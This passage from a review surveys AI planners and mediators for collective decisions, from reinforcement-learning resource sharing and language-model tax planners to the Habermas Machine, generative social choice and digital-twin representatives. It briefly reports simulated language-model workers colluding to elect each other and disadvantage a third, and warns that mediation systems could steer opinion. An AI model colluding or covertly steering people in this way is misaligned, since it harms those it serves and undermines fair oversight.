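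Players kept about 150% more under the AI planner than under proportional sharing, the best of the three simple rules. They also shared the proceeds more equally, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. But all four players were still active at the end of about 36% of the planner's games, not far above the 30% under the mixed rule.

The planner had learned to be strict when the pool was low and to share more equally when it was full. It often cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it tempted them back with a generous offer. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates part of this behaviour by letting $w$ depend on the size of the pool:

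$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, $w$ is only 0.32, and at 150 it is practically zero, so shares are proportional until the pool has almost refilled.

In a second experiment, where the researchers explained the hand-written rules to the players, people earned about as much under this rule as under the AI planner, and their earnings were more equal. The team then retrained the planner on the data from all these games and ran a third experiment, with 80 groups under each rule. This time players earned more under the planner than under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal. The players still clearly preferred the simple rule. They judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and said they would rather play under it again.

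This is the closest the research comes to directly testing the two views against each other. The retrained planner did better on the outcome it was optimising, but people said they preferred its rival. They may have preferred it partly because somebody could explain its rule. But the players may also have cared about equality, which was not in the planner's objective. If so, the planner was maximising the wrong outcome. Experience does not seem to have been the problem. In a fourth experiment, groups that played three games in a row under the retrained planner earned more as they went on, while groups under proportional sharing earned less.

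*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the game to networks of 50 simulated players. Each player has a pool that she shares with her neighbours, and she tends to copy neighbours who are doing well. Equal sharing again destroyed cooperation. Proportional sharing kept about half the players cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks with a few highly connected players, a trained planner got nearly everyone to cooperate and brought the coefficient down to about 0.3.

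The planner reached this result only when it had the right examples to imitate. Training failed in all eight attempts without examples, and in all eight with examples of only the equal and proportional rules. It succeeded in seven of eight once the examples included the simple rule from the earlier experiments. The trained planner was unreliable on new networks and over longer runs. Oin and colleagues derived a simpler rule from it that treats pools differently according to how well connected their owners are, and this rule was more reliable. In both projects, the search was most useful as a source of ideas for a rule that people could write down.

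### Language models as workers and planners

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which 100 copies of a small language model play different workers, with incomes and occupations based on US census data. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers decide how many hours to work, and another copy of the model acts as planner and proposes tax rates. The models' internal settings never change, so they adjust their choices only in response to a written record of what happened before.

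In the main test, the planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% over the US schedule. Taxes that the team found through a Saez-style search raised it by 114%, and a Saez schedule also beat the planner's taxes in a second test. These results do not fit the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions. The Saez schedules started from the planner's solutions, though, so the formula might have done worse without them. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat the Saez taxes in a different simulation.

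Karten and colleagues' measure of welfare is also only partly based on outcomes. In the main test, a simulated worker loses utility whenever the language model playing her judges that she would be dissatisfied with her taxes, and this penalty is large enough that one badly set tax bracket can halve her utility. The planner is therefore partly optimising opinions that a language model generates.

The team also let the workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept the third about 25% worse off. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's tax policy. The first run illustrates the main complaint against optimising votes, but two runs with copies of one language model are not evidence about how people vote.

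### Choosing what to measure

Suppose a planner has to choose between two tax policies for four people. The incomes below are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 20 | 50 |
| Cat | 20 | 50 |
| Dan | 140 | 50 |
| Total income | **200** | 160 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Equality × total income | 80 | **120** |
| Lowest income | **20** | 10 |

A planner that maximises total income picks Policy A. One that uses the AI Economist's formula picks Policy B, because Policy B has an equality factor of 0.75, compared with 0.4 for Policy A. Both planners have the same facts and make no mistakes, and more data about the economy would not make them agree.

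Choosing to "care about equality" does not settle which policy to adopt. Policy B narrows the gap between rich and poor but halves the income of Ann, the poorest person. A planner that maximises the lowest income would therefore choose the same policy as one that maximises the total. A vote would not settle it either, because if everyone voted for the policy that gave them the higher income, the result would be a tie.

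The same thing happened in Gather-Trade-Build. The Saez taxes always scored higher than the US schedule on the weighted sum of utilities, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Zheng and colleagues consider the freedom to choose any objective a strength of their method, but it also lets users choose a bad one. Equality times productivity, for instance, counts coins but not effort, so a tax that got everybody to work to exhaustion could score well.

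Multiplying equality by output also protects equality less than it may seem to, because a planner can halve equality and still score higher if it more than doubles output. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models hand out tasks to 12 less capable models and scored them on equality times return on cost. They multiplied the two so that no model could do well by sacrificing one entirely for the other. Yet a simple rule that gave the tasks to the most efficient recipients outscored all 20 models, with an equality factor of only 0.25.

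Letting a language model choose the objective doesn't avoid these problems. Most of the models that Shi and colleagues tested favoured productive recipients even though this produced great inequality, and assigning the tasks at random would have scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. The models favoured equality more when the instructions included threats or temptations, and less when the length of their answers was limited. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a city that asked one for "the best" tax would still be adopting an objective that nobody had chosen.

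### Letting people vote on the objective

*Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include two from the AI Economist team, proposes *Social Environment Design*. People vote on the objective, and an AI system searches for the policy that best achieves it.

Each round starts with people reporting their preferences among a list of welfare functions, such as total utility or the utility of the worst-off person. A voting rule turns the reports into one objective, $w$. The planner then looks for the policy $\phi$ that solves

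$$\max_{\phi}\; w(\phi,\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\phi_0,\phi)\le\delta$$

where $\pi$ stands for how people behave under the policy. The condition on the right limits how far the new policy may depart from a starting policy $\phi_0$. People live under the result for a while and then vote again, and the next round begins where the last one ended.

As an example, the team programmed a game in which players pick apples that stop growing back if anyone strips an area bare. A planner taxes the harvest and shares out the revenue. Its objective is

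$$\eta \times \text{total apples} + (1-\eta) \times \text{apples of the worst-off player}$$

and the players' preferences determine $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues published the code but no results, so the proposal remains untested.

Letting people vote on the planner's objective answers the objection that researchers impose their own values, and it asks people a question they may be better placed to answer. Few people can say what a 5% higher rate on one tax bracket would do to the price of wood, but many have a view on whether the poorest should come first. If the players in the common-pool game wanted more equality, they could have voted for it, and the planner could have looked for a rule that provided it. Zhang and colleagues add that the voting rule need not be a simple majority, which might help protect minorities.

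However, somebody still has to write the list. In the apple game, people can choose any balance between total income and the lowest income, but they cannot vote to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Policy A in the table above has both the higher total and the higher lowest income, so it would win whatever value of $\eta$ they chose. Ben and Cat would each earn 30 more under Policy B but would have no way to vote for it.

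Voters would also need to know what an objective leads to. If Ann voted for "equality" because she was poor, and the planner took that to mean a lower Gini coefficient, she could lose half her income. To find this out, she would have to look at the policies herself, which the division of labour was supposed to spare her.

People might also misreport their preferences. In the apple game, $\eta$ is the players' average selfishness, which the program can read directly, but real people would have to state theirs. Suppose three people report 0.5 and a fourth wants 0.6. If she answers honestly, the average is 0.525. If she says 1, it is 0.625, which is closer to what she wants. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a planner could give people a reason to answer truthfully, and they list the protection of minority views among the unsolved problems. A majority can vote for an objective that will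 produce rules in its favour, just as it can vote for those rules directly.

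## The case for drafting what people can agree on

Votes on rules and votes on objectives both count preferences people already have. A third group of researchers would use AI earlier, while people are still making up their minds, to help them find a position they share and put it into words.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how people in the United States worked out a rule for allocating kidney transplants without AI. In the early 2000s, the rule took account of how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life a kidney would probably give them. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and experts argued over the rule through many rounds of public consultation. The process took 20 years, but it produced a ten-variable formula that doctors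 and patient groups praised. A vote at the outset could not have chosen this formula, because nobody had written it yet.

Some governments convene *citizens' assemblies*, groups of randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Assemblies are expensive, have room for few people, and often give confident speakers more than their share of the time. The political scientist James Fishkin calls this a trilemma, because it is hard to have wide participation, careful discussion and an equal say for everyone all at once. Tessler and colleagues think language models could ease this trade-off.

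### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt is the *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The system works like a mediator who talks to each side in private and then proposes something all of them might accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The team, which included Koster and Summerfield from Democratic AI, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK.

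Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion, which the others never see. A language model trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly then reads the five opinions and writes 16 candidate "group statements".

A second, smaller model then takes one person's opinion and one candidate statement and outputs a score for how much that person is likely to agree. The team trained it on earlier participants' rankings, applying the same S-shaped curve as the voting formula in Democratic AI to the gap between two statements' scores. Scoring every candidate for every person produces five predicted rankings of the 16 statements.

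The system combines these rankings in a simulated election using the *Schulze method*, which compares the statements two at a time and counts how many people rank each above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins, and a further rule settles cases where no statement does. The team chose this method because a language model can easily write near-copies that split the vote. For example, three of the five people might prefer three almost identical statements to a fourth, but each put a different one first, while the other two people put the fourth first. Counting only first choices would elect the fourth statement with two votes, but under the Schulze method it loses each comparison by three to two.

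The team runs this procedure several times and shows the winning statements to the five people, who rank them themselves. Each person then writes a critique of the statement that ranked highest. The system drafts new candidates from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and holds another simulated election. The people rank the new winners, then choose between the first statement and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

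### What happened in the groups

To compare the system with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the system's. The groups preferred the system's statements 56% of the time and endorsed them more strongly, even after the team adjusted for their greater length. But the mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the system is better than a professional.

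Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the team ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements used them. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

The discussions also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, but it did rise in groups that preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be private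 mediation itself rather than anything specific to the AI. After 60% of discussions, participants said their view had not changed.

To see how the system treated minorities, the team converted each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell on a line between "yes" and "no". On questions that divided a group, an average of 29% of members were in the minority. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which suggests that people in the minority used their critiques to move the text towards their view. Yet people's own views moved towards the majority more often, with the majority growing in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. Outside raters saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view.

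The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, who discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused these shifts, but that does not rule out deliberate steering by someone who controlled such a system.

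The assembly had no expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does nothing to inform people and is meant for those who are already informed. So the final statements record what people would accept after hearing a summary of their neighbours' views, which falls short of an informed preference. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI assistant that uses vetted material to answer questions, but warn that it could lead people towards predetermined conclusions.

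### Does it still optimise for approval?

The Habermas Machine has more in common with vote-optimising than it may seem. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers which statements people prefer instead of asking them. Like the system in Democratic AI, it holds elections among simulated voters and keeps the winner. When its developers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements.

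The election only chooses among 16 drafts, which gives less opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes than the Democratic AI team's method of adjusting a network through millions of simulated votes. A second difference is that the people concerned read, rank and object to the winning drafts. However, they can object only to the drafts they see, and they never see one that the model wrongly predicts they will dislike.

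Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who struggle to put their views into words or do not write standard English. They doubt that any model will ever predict preferences perfectly. They propose letting people see and correct the predictions made about them, and having the system ask questions when it is unsure. This would replace some predicted preferences with stated ones, but the team has not tested it.

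### Agreement through vagueness

Everybody might endorse the statement "the city should deal with traffic fairly", but that would not help the city choose a policy. A system that searches for statements people will endorse could easily learn to write ones this vague.

The machine's statements to small groups apparently weren't bland, since outside raters found them more informative than the human mediators'. But Tessler and colleagues accept that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They propose working in tiers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level, which would help them notice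 if the system had misreported their table. It is less clear that tiers would prevent blandness, because each new statement would be a compromise between statements that were already compromises.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran into the problem with simulated people. AI agents, each representing an invented person, discussed rules for governing swarms of other AI agents while another agent drafted the policy. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed so readily that the drafting ended at the earliest possible round. The team switched to a task of dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. The Habermas Machine might also be easier to judge if its groups had to agree on a specific number, such as a toll or a budget, which can't be worded vaguely.

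Other critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. On this view, a system that searches for consensus may hinder the free exchange of reasons that makes deliberation worth having. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. It can set out where people differ, and participants may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it weakens the claim that endorsement shows people have found a shared position.

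### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements, or *slate*, in which every sizeable group should find its own view, rather than one statement to suit everybody. An ordinary vote is limited to the options on the ballot. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for instance, people could not choose anything between staying in the European Union and leaving it. A language model can write options that nobody had listed and predict how people would rate them.

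The method asks the model two kinds of question. One is how well a given statement captures a given person's view. The other is a request for a new statement that suits a set of people $S$, chosen to maximise

$$\max\nolimits_{(r)}\{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}$$

where $u_i(\alpha)$ is how well statement $\alpha$ captures person $i$'s view, and $\max_{(r)}$ means the $r$-th highest of these values. If $r$ is the size of the whole set, the model has to please the least satisfied person as much as it can. A smaller $r$ lets it write something sharper for a smaller group.

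In this invented example, twelve residents, split into three groups of four, rate four statements about a congestion charge on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Statement | Want better buses | Worry about low earners | Oppose the charge | Total from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge drivers and spend the money on buses | 4 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| Charge drivers but exempt low earners | 3 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Do not charge drivers | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
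| Deal with traffic fairly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 |

With $r=12$, the vague statement wins, because each of the others has somebody who rates it 0. A ranked vote for a single statement would avoid the vague one, since eight of the twelve prefer either version of the charge to it, but the four opponents would get nothing. Choosing the three statements with the highest totals would hardly help, because the opponents would get only the vague one.

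Fish and colleagues prove that their method meets a standard they call *balanced justified representation*. The method matches each of $n$ people to one of the $k$ statements in a slate, with about $n/k$ people per statement. Under this standard, if a group of at least $n/k$ people would all rate the same statement at $\vartheta$ or higher, at least one of them must be matched to a statement she rates at $\vartheta$ or higher.

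Here $n/k$ is 4. The four opponents would all give "do not charge drivers" a 4, so at least one of them must be matched to a statement she rates 4. The same goes for the other two groups, and of the four statements in the table, only the first three together meet the standard. To select them, the method sets $r=4$ and finds a statement that four people would rate highly. It matches those people to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the search with the rest.

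Only one member of each group is guaranteed a good match, and three opponents among the twelve would be too few for the guarantee to apply. But the guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those in the table.

It also assumes that the language model's answers are perfect. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for answers that are only roughly right. In the simplest case, if predicted ratings are off by at most $\beta$ and new statements fall short of the best possible by at most $\delta$, the rating guaranteed to a group drops by $2\beta+\delta$. If $\beta$ were 0.25 and $\delta$ were 0.5, the opponents could be sure only that one of them was matched with a statement she rated at least 3.

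Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, collecting written opinions from 100 US residents and having the system reduce them to five statements. They then surveyed another 100 people and matched them to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive on such a divisive subject, and vague statements would be unlikely to achieve it. But the five statements describe a disagreement without settling it. A city with the first three statements in the table would know what its residents think but would still have to decide whether to charge drivers.

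### Stand-ins for citizens

These systems all need people to spend time writing and reading. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI has made mediation faster but hasn't reduced the work of taking part, and it explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A *digital twin* is a language model set up to answer as a particular person would. *Augmented democracy* is the idea that citizens could use such agents to take part in far more decisions than they have time for.

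A twin is useful only if it represents the person accurately. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), includes a study first published in 2024 that used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 people had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half of these people, then had the models predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political leaning.

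The best model predicted 77% of the choices correctly and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assumes people always choose their own side's policies. That rule can't predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, but the models predicted 65 to 77% of these correctly. They were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. Some models also gave inconsistent answers when the order of the two policies changed.

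All six models are now old, and newer ones might do better, but a better model would not remove one limit of the design. The predictions used only a person's background, so two people of the same age, education, town and politics would get the same predictions. That is good enough for estimating what a population wants. With the choices of only 5% of the participants, the researchers could account for about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity, and adding predictions for others raised that to about 75%. But the predictions are a poor basis for speaking for an individual, because even the best model would get about one in four of her decisions wrong.

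The thesis also simulates legislators, who leave a much fuller record. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their speeches and votes between 2003 and 2023, and tested them on 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote. For each party, a mediating model drafted a short statement of the party's position, the agents commented on how well it represented them, and the model revised it over five rounds. He divided each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records, and counted how many factions the statement represented well and how many the party's own press release did.

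The agents rated how well each text represented them, which favoured statements that the model had revised to satisfy them. To check this, Gudiño-Rosero repeated the comparison using a language model's ratings, which were based on the lawmakers' actual speeches about the proposals. The table shows how often the simulated statement clearly did better than the press release on each measure, and how closely the two sets of ratings agreed on the press releases.

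| Party | Better, judged by the agents | Better, judged from speeches | Correlation between the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (left) | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens (left) | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals (centre-right) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party (socially conservative) | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

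The gains are convincing for the two left-wing parties. The Centre does well on both measures, but its agents' ratings agree only weakly with those based on speeches. The Liberals lose most of their advantage in the check. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative parties may contain a wider range of views, or that their members less often say outright what they want done. He notes that parties write press releases to persuade and to show unity, so a statement that covers more factions does not necessarily describe the party's position more accurately.

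### Speaking for people who can answer back

Anthis and colleagues asked the people being represented what they thought. Each of 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents, each representing an invented person. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

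People gave the direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10 for satisfaction, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. By these scores, agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap, which matches their results on a longer questionnaire. People rated the agents and the direct discussion about equally fair.

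Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. They were still less satisfied than when they spoke for themselves, and the accuracy of the representation did not explain the difference. Some felt they had no control after the interview, and one complained that her agent had been "steamrolled". People also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part themselves, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 when an agent took part for them. If deliberation is meant to get people to reconsider their views, sending an agent makes it slightly less effective.

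An agent can also be more or less effective for reasons unrelated to the merits of its case. In 5,947 discussions among agents for invented people, Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. They added up the differences across the four priorities, halved the sum and subtracted the result from 100. If a person wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group settled on 25% each, the differences would add up to 40 and the score would be 80.

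Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. They also did better when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the other four models. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving agents equal speaking budgets, which might reduce the advantage of writing longer messages but would not help someone whose agent ran on a weaker model.

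The study is a proof of concept, and no participant deliberated with another human. When the team asked people to compare being represented by an agent with taking part in a human discussion, opinion split evenly, though they had not tried a human discussion. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may leave less room for trust and empathy, although people may speak more frankly when nobody else is listening.

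Stand-ins also cannot consent for the people they represent, however accurate they are. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. Similarly, when a twin accepts a compromise, it only predicts that its owner would accept it. She may also have missed arguments that would have changed her mind.

Gudiño-Rosero's simulated lawmakers cannot cast votes. He ties their positions to votes that the real lawmakers cast, and says the system should not replace political representation. Anthis and colleagues want agents to amplify what people say, mainly in discussions that are too numerous, technical or confidential for those people to join. Such discussions usually have no public input otherwise, so a forecast of someone's views that they can inspect and correct may be an improvement. The case for these forecasts is much weaker where people could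 have taken part themselves, which most participants in the experiment preferred to do.

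## The case against preferences as the target

Votes, group statements and digital twins all start from what people want or would accept. A fourth group of researchers argues that an AI system should treat these preferences as evidence at most, and aim at something else. Much of their case comes from economists and philosophers who asked, long before AI, whether people's choices show what is good for them.

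### Self-interest, sympathy and commitment

Economists commonly describe a person by a single ranking of her options. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that they use this ranking to predict what she will choose, to measure how well off she is and to sum up what she thinks should be done, although the three can differ.

Sen distinguished two motives from plain self-interest. A person acts from *sympathy* when someone else's suffering makes her feel worse, so that helping him helps her too. She acts from *commitment* when she does what she thinks is right although she expects to be worse off for it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that commitment is the greater threat to the standard theory. Economists can handle sympathy by counting other people's welfare as part of the person's own, but a person who acts from commitment may get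 what she chose without being better off.

Suppose a resident votes for a congestion charge that will cost her 400 euros a year and bring her no benefit, because she thinks drivers should pay for the harm they cause. A system that learns only from votes would treat her as someone who gains from the charge. If it then tried to please her more, it might exempt her from paying, which would defeat her reason for voting yes.

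### Coming to want what one can get

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain *adaptive preferences*. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he used the term narrowly, for cases in which a person finds it painful to want what she cannot have and stops wanting it without noticing. Elster worried that a policymaker who only satisfies preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox.

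An AI system that allocates bus services by stated demand could perpetuate existing gaps in service. People in a district that has never had an evening bus may have stopped thinking about evenings out, and so rate evening buses as unimportant. The system would then allocate the fewest evening buses to people who rated them low because they had never had them.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men and did not protest, because she thought that was just how things were. Nussbaum would judge policies by a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics. The list also overrides the preferences of people who would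 deny these things to others.

However, observers can easily mistake resignation for a changed preference. Jayamma may have wanted equal pay all along and seen no point in asking. In that case her preference was sound, and it would be a mistake to infer what she wanted from her silence.

Adaptation does not always distort preferences. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what she can do, but she still really likes swimming. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and proposes using the person's own appraisal of them to tell the good ones from the bad. Some of the drivers who came to favour Stockholm's charge may have adapted to it in this way, but that is not enough reason to discount their later view.

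### What a vote expresses

Brennan and Lomasky (1993), in *Democracy and Decision*, raise a different problem, which affects even voters who know exactly what they want. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter has little reason to choose the outcome that she would choose if the decision were hers alone. On their account, she votes for a policy if

$$p\,B + E > 0$$

where $B$ is what the policy is worth to her, $p$ is the chance that her vote decides the result, and $E$ is the satisfaction she gets from supporting the policy instead of opposing it. For the resident who would pay 400 euros, $B$ is −400. If her chance of deciding the referendum is one in 100,000, the expected cost of voting yes is less than half a cent. Almost any satisfaction from voting for clean air, or for her party, outweighs it. Brennan and Lomasky compare such voters to fans cheering at a football match.

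This does not make the vote worthless. A person may use it to express a commitment that she could not realistically act on alone, and then her vote is closer to her values than her shopping is. She may equally use it to express spite. Laboratory evidence has also raised doubts about the theory. In *Voting When Money and Morals Conflict*, Tyran (2004) had people vote on whether everyone in the group should give money to charity. They were not clearly more generous when their own vote was less likely to decide the outcome, but they tended to vote yes if they expected others to.

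The Democratic AI experiments left little room for expressive voting. Every vote changed the odds of playing under a given referee, so voting against one's interest made a worse outcome more likely, and the referees had no parties or stated principles for players to support. In a city referendum on an AI-designed tax, a single vote would be very unlikely to change the result, and voters could use it to support a party or principle.

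### What people say they would pay

Economists have argued for decades about surveys that ask people what they would pay for something nobody sells, such as a clean river. The dispute intensified after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, because such surveys could affect how much Exxon owed.

One objection is *hypothetical bias*, people's tendency to promise more than they would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that compared promises with real payments. In the median comparison, people promised 1.35 times what they paid, but in some the gap was far larger. If everyone exaggerated by the same proportion, the ranking of policies would not change.

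*Insensitivity to scope* is harder to correct. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for a measure to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. Different groups read that it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

Suppose an AI system took these answers at face value. It would value one programme that saves 200,000 birds at $88 per person, and a hundred programmes that save 2,000 birds each at $8,000 per person in total, although both options save the same number of birds. The system would therefore favour splitting large policies into small ones.

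Defenders of the surveys reply that this one was badly designed. Respondents also read that the deaths came to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population, which may have sounded much the same. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) lists more than 30 studies in which people offered to pay more for a larger benefit. So the bird survey shows how badly such a measure can fail, but not that it usually does. The designer of an AI system would need to test for this problem before using the answers as an objective.

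### Four assumptions about preferences and AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply similar doubts to AI. They identify four assumptions behind the usual practice of aligning AI systems with preferences and argue that each fails outside narrow tasks.

The most basic assumption is that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a single scale of utility can represent what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Someone might have to choose between severe poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred euros on one side would decide the choice, and it would not. Methods for collecting moral judgements tend to hide such cases. *Can AI Model the Complexities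 of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) points out that the standard methods assume stable preferences, which they often represent with a linear formula.

Many people also assume that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The usual argument is that anyone with gaps in her preferences is open to exploitation. Suppose the woman above cannot rank the two countries, and somebody offers her the democracy plus a hundred euros. She swaps this for the comfortable country, then swaps that for the democracy without the money, and has lost a hundred euros for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Gaps in her preferences therefore need not be irrational, and an AI system that fills them in would be attributing to her a view she does not hold. Expected utility theory also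 covers only how to satisfy her preferences, not whether they are worth satisfying.

The third assumption is that an AI system serving one person should do whatever best satisfies her preferences. But her preferences change with her circumstances, and sometimes the system itself changes them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a test based on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold a system to the norms of its role. A good assistant, for example, helps someone understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better. They argue that much existing training already works this way, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. The ratings then serve as evidence about a standard, not as the target.

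The last assumption is that a system serving many people should add up their preferences. Its main support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility for an outcome $x$ must be a weighted sum of theirs:

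$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Anyone who rejects the first two assumptions can reject this one too, because the theorem depends on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think designers often add up the wrong thing. If most people say they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, that is evidence about their enjoyment, but it does not settle whether the stories' authors should have a veto.

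They propose a contractualist alternative, in which the people a system affects negotiate the norms for its role. For a system that drafts by-laws, these norms might require it to state who would lose from each proposal and which alternatives it had rejected. Such norms would do more to govern how the system behaves than to settle what it proposes. For example, a city council could enforce all of them and still not know whether to charge drivers two euros or four.

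Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This is plausible, but they propose a research agenda and don't test the claim. When people disagree, the researchers suggest using the norms those people *would* agree to, but somebody has to predict what those norms are.

### The moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend looks for a place that is open and quiet enough to talk in. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

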